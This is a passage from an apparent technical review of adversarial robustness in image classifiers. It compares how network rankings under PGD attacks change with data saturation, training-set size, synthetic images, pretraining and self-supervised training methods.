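After standard training, the ranking was the same on all three datasets. A plain network of five convolutional layers beat ResNet-8, which beat ResNet-50. On chest X-rays at 1/255, the plain network kept 88.4%, ResNet-8 kept 15.1% and ResNet-50 kept 0.8%. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore advise anyone who can't use adversarial training to choose the smallest network that is accurate enough. But they used only gradient-based attacks, and such a large lead is a reason to check the plain network for gradient masking.

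They also repeated standard training ten times for each network, using different random splits of the data, which gives a rare measurement of how much robustness varies between runs. On skin lesions, the standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.85 points on clean images and 14.9 points under PGD at 0.1/255. Some of that variation comes from the splits and the small test samples. But if networks trained on Flowers-102 vary nearly as much, VGG-16's 9-point lead could be due to chance differences between training runs.

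### The same pictures with different pixel values

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images but kept the pictures recognizable and the labels the same. They replaced each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

where p is the saturation level. At p = 2 nothing changes, and higher levels push each value towards 0 or 1. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.83 at p = 8. They then trained new networks on the changed images and tested them on images changed in the same way.

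The table compares two 28-layer wide ResNets, one with layers four times as wide as the other's. The PGD attack used ten steps and a maximum perturbation of 8/255.

| Saturation level | Wide, clean accuracy (standard training) | Narrow, PGD accuracy (adversarial training) | Wide, PGD accuracy (adversarial training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 34.4% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original images) | 95.0% | 45.5% | 43.2% |
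| 4 | 93.8% | 60.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 74.9% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 75.5% | 79.4% |

Clean accuracy after standard training hardly changes between levels 1 and 16, but robust accuracy after adversarial training more than doubles. The ranking of the two networks also changes, with the narrow one leading by 2.3 points on the original images but trailing by 3.6 at level 4.

Overfitting probably explains why the wide network is behind on the original images. It classified 90.3% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.2% of attacked test images, while the narrow network classified 50.4% and 45.5% correctly. At level 4, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 47 to 36 points for the wide network and grew from 5 to 17 points for the narrow one. Ding and colleagues trained for about 200 epochs. Adversarially trained networks often do better if training stops earlier,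 so early stopping might have put the wide network ahead on the original images too.

It is less clear why saturation makes networks so much more robust. The attacker's limited room to change saturated pixels seems to explain little of the effect. A pixel already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, but letting PGD go outside the valid range barely changed the results. Saturation also increases the distance between images of different classes, which correlated with robustness. Distance may not be the full explanation, because accuracy under attack ranged from 91.3% to 98.6% on versions of MNIST with the same average distance between classes.

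A theoretical example by Ding and colleagues shows how much the data alone can matter. Every pixel value is random between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether the first pixel is above one half. A perfect classifier exists, but an attacker with budget ε can fool it only when that pixel is within ε of one half. This happens for a share 2ε of images, or about 6% when ε is 8/255.

If the class depends on whether the average of all the pixels is above one half, a classifier can be perfect on unaltered images but easy to attack. In images with 3,072 pixel values, the average rarely strays far from one half, and an attacker can shift it by the full ε = 8/255 by moving every pixel in the same direction. The bound 1 − 1/(4dε²), where d is the number of pixel values, implies that the attack succeeds on at least 91.7% of images.

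In CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary brightness adjustments changed robust accuracy, while clean accuracy after standard training stayed about the same. Two photo collections with the same classes could therefore give different robustness scores because their lighting or camera settings differ.

### Why does robust learning need more images?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained networks on subsets of standard datasets and found that the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. They also studied the problem in simple mathematical models.

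Suppose, for example, that each input has 10,000 features. Each feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5, and the attacker can shift every feature by 0.5. A learner flips the signs of all training examples from the second class, averages these with the examples from the first class, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

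| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | about 99% |

With one training example, each weight is the true value of 1 plus a large random error. On a clean input, these errors mostly cancel out over 10,000 features. But the attacker knows the weights and shifts each feature in the direction that lowers the score, so the errors add up. The weights average about 4.1 in absolute value, so the attack lowers the score by about 2 per feature, while the true signal contributes only 1. With nine examples, the errors are smaller and the average falls to 1.6, so the attack lowers the score by only 0.8 per feature. The extra examples hardly affect clean accuracy.

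Ding and colleagues saw much the same on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on attacked test images kept rising, without levelling off, as they increased the training set from 1,000 images to all 50,000. On MNIST, it had levelled off by 27,000 training images.

Not all the extra images need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and changes of answer caused by the attack. Measuring whether an answer changes doesn't require knowing the right one, so a network can learn from unlabeled images to keep its answers stable. Adding unlabeled images improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

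More training data doesn't always improve an adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in some simple models, more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between a robust classifier and an ordinary one. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) adds that a robust model's clean accuracy can rise, fall, or dip and then recover as the training set grows.

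### Do larger networks gain more from synthetic images?

If overfitting limits larger networks, they should gain more from extra images. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, accuracy under attack fell by 47 points from training to test images for the wide ResNet and by 5 points for the narrow one. Closing a quarter of the wide network's gap would put it well ahead of the narrow one, which had little to gain without fitting its training images better. A ranking by size based on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images may therefore not hold with far more data.

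Researchers now get those images mostly from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that all the top models on RobustBench's adversarial leaderboards use generated data. It also notes that synthetic images still differ visibly from real ones, which limits their value for training.

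*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains two wide ResNets (WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10) and a vision transformer with up to 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The two ResNets are equally wide and differ by only six layers, so comparing them can't show much about the effect of size. A better test would be to train a narrow ResNet and a much wider one, each with and without the synthetic images, and stop each run at its best validation score.

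Extra data may also shrink the differences between designs. Peng and colleagues' modified WRN-70-16 had a smaller lead when the models were trained with extra data, although other parts of the training recipe had also changed.

### Pretraining and robust fine-tuning

When a dataset is small, researchers usually fine-tune a network that was trained on a larger one, meaning they continue training it on the new images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested how the starting network affects adversarial fine-tuning. It covers 1,440 configurations, combining 40 pretrained networks, two adversarial training losses, three fine-tuning schedules and six small datasets, including Flowers-102. The networks come from 19 architectures with 5 to 90 million parameters.

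Its scores combine accuracy on clean images, under AutoAttack with three kinds of perturbation limit, and on images with common damage such as blur. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning the whole network, a convolutional network scored highest on each of the six datasets. A ConvNeXt with ordinary supervised pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet did best overall, averaging 66% accuracy across all datasets and tests.

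The best kind of pretraining depended on how much fine-tuning followed. When fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or trained only the final layer, adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the highest-ranked one came ninth. Pretraining also affected how much a larger network helped. Going from medium to large networks raised the average score by 43% with ordinary supervised pretraining but by only 12% with adversarial pretraining, where the medium networks were already good.

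These results show that an architecture's rank can depend on its pretrained weights and on how long it trains afterwards. The study left out VGG and DenseNet, and its scores reflect more than PGD robustness.

According to *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020), Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2019 that ordinary ImageNet pretraining did not make networks more robust after adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR, but adversarial pretraining helped substantially. The 2025 study found more benefit from ordinary pretraining, possibly because its training sets are much smaller than CIFAR's and a good starting point matters more with less data.

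Bortsova and colleagues found that pretraining also helps attackers who don't use the target's weights. In their tests on medical networks, adversarial examples made on one pretrained network often fooled other pretrained networks, and did so much more often than examples passed between networks trained from random weights. This held even when the two networks had different architectures. Pretraining on the same images may therefore give different architectures some of the same weaknesses.

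### The same images with different training methods

The training method can change the ranking even when the training images stay the same. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares networks trained on ImageNet without labels. Self-supervised methods of this kind train a network to produce similar outputs for different crops or recolourings of the same picture. DINO and MoCo v3, two such methods, are each available for both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer of similar size. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after 20 PGD steps with a budget of 0.25, which must mean a quarter of a pixel level.

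| Training method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 25.65% | 50.98% |
| MoCo v3 | 42.39% | 33.35% |

The transformer's accuracy under attack is 25 points higher than ResNet-50's with DINO and 9 points lower with MoCo v3. Switching from DINO to MoCo v3 raises ResNet-50's accuracy under attack by 17 points and lowers the transformer's by 18. Clean accuracy was between 73% and 77% for all four networks, so it explains little of these differences. A study using only DINO and a study using only MoCo v3 would have reached opposite conclusions about which architecture is more robust.

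The budget is very small, and the results at 1/255 are harder to trust because the DINO transformer had 0.00% accuracy after 20 steps but 3.84% after 40. Doubling the steps should not make an attack noticeably weaker.

Çağatan and colleagues also compared eight ResNet-50s, seven trained with self-supervised methods and one with labels. Under the 20-step attack, their accuracy ranged from 25.65% to 42.41%. When the researchers moved these networks to other datasets and retrained only the final layer, the networks that had lost the most accuracy to attacks on ImageNet usually lost the most again, with a rank correlation of 0.79. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was only 0.12. Eight networks are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a network's PGD robustness on ImageNet seems to be a poor predictor of its robustness after full fine-tuning on another dataset.
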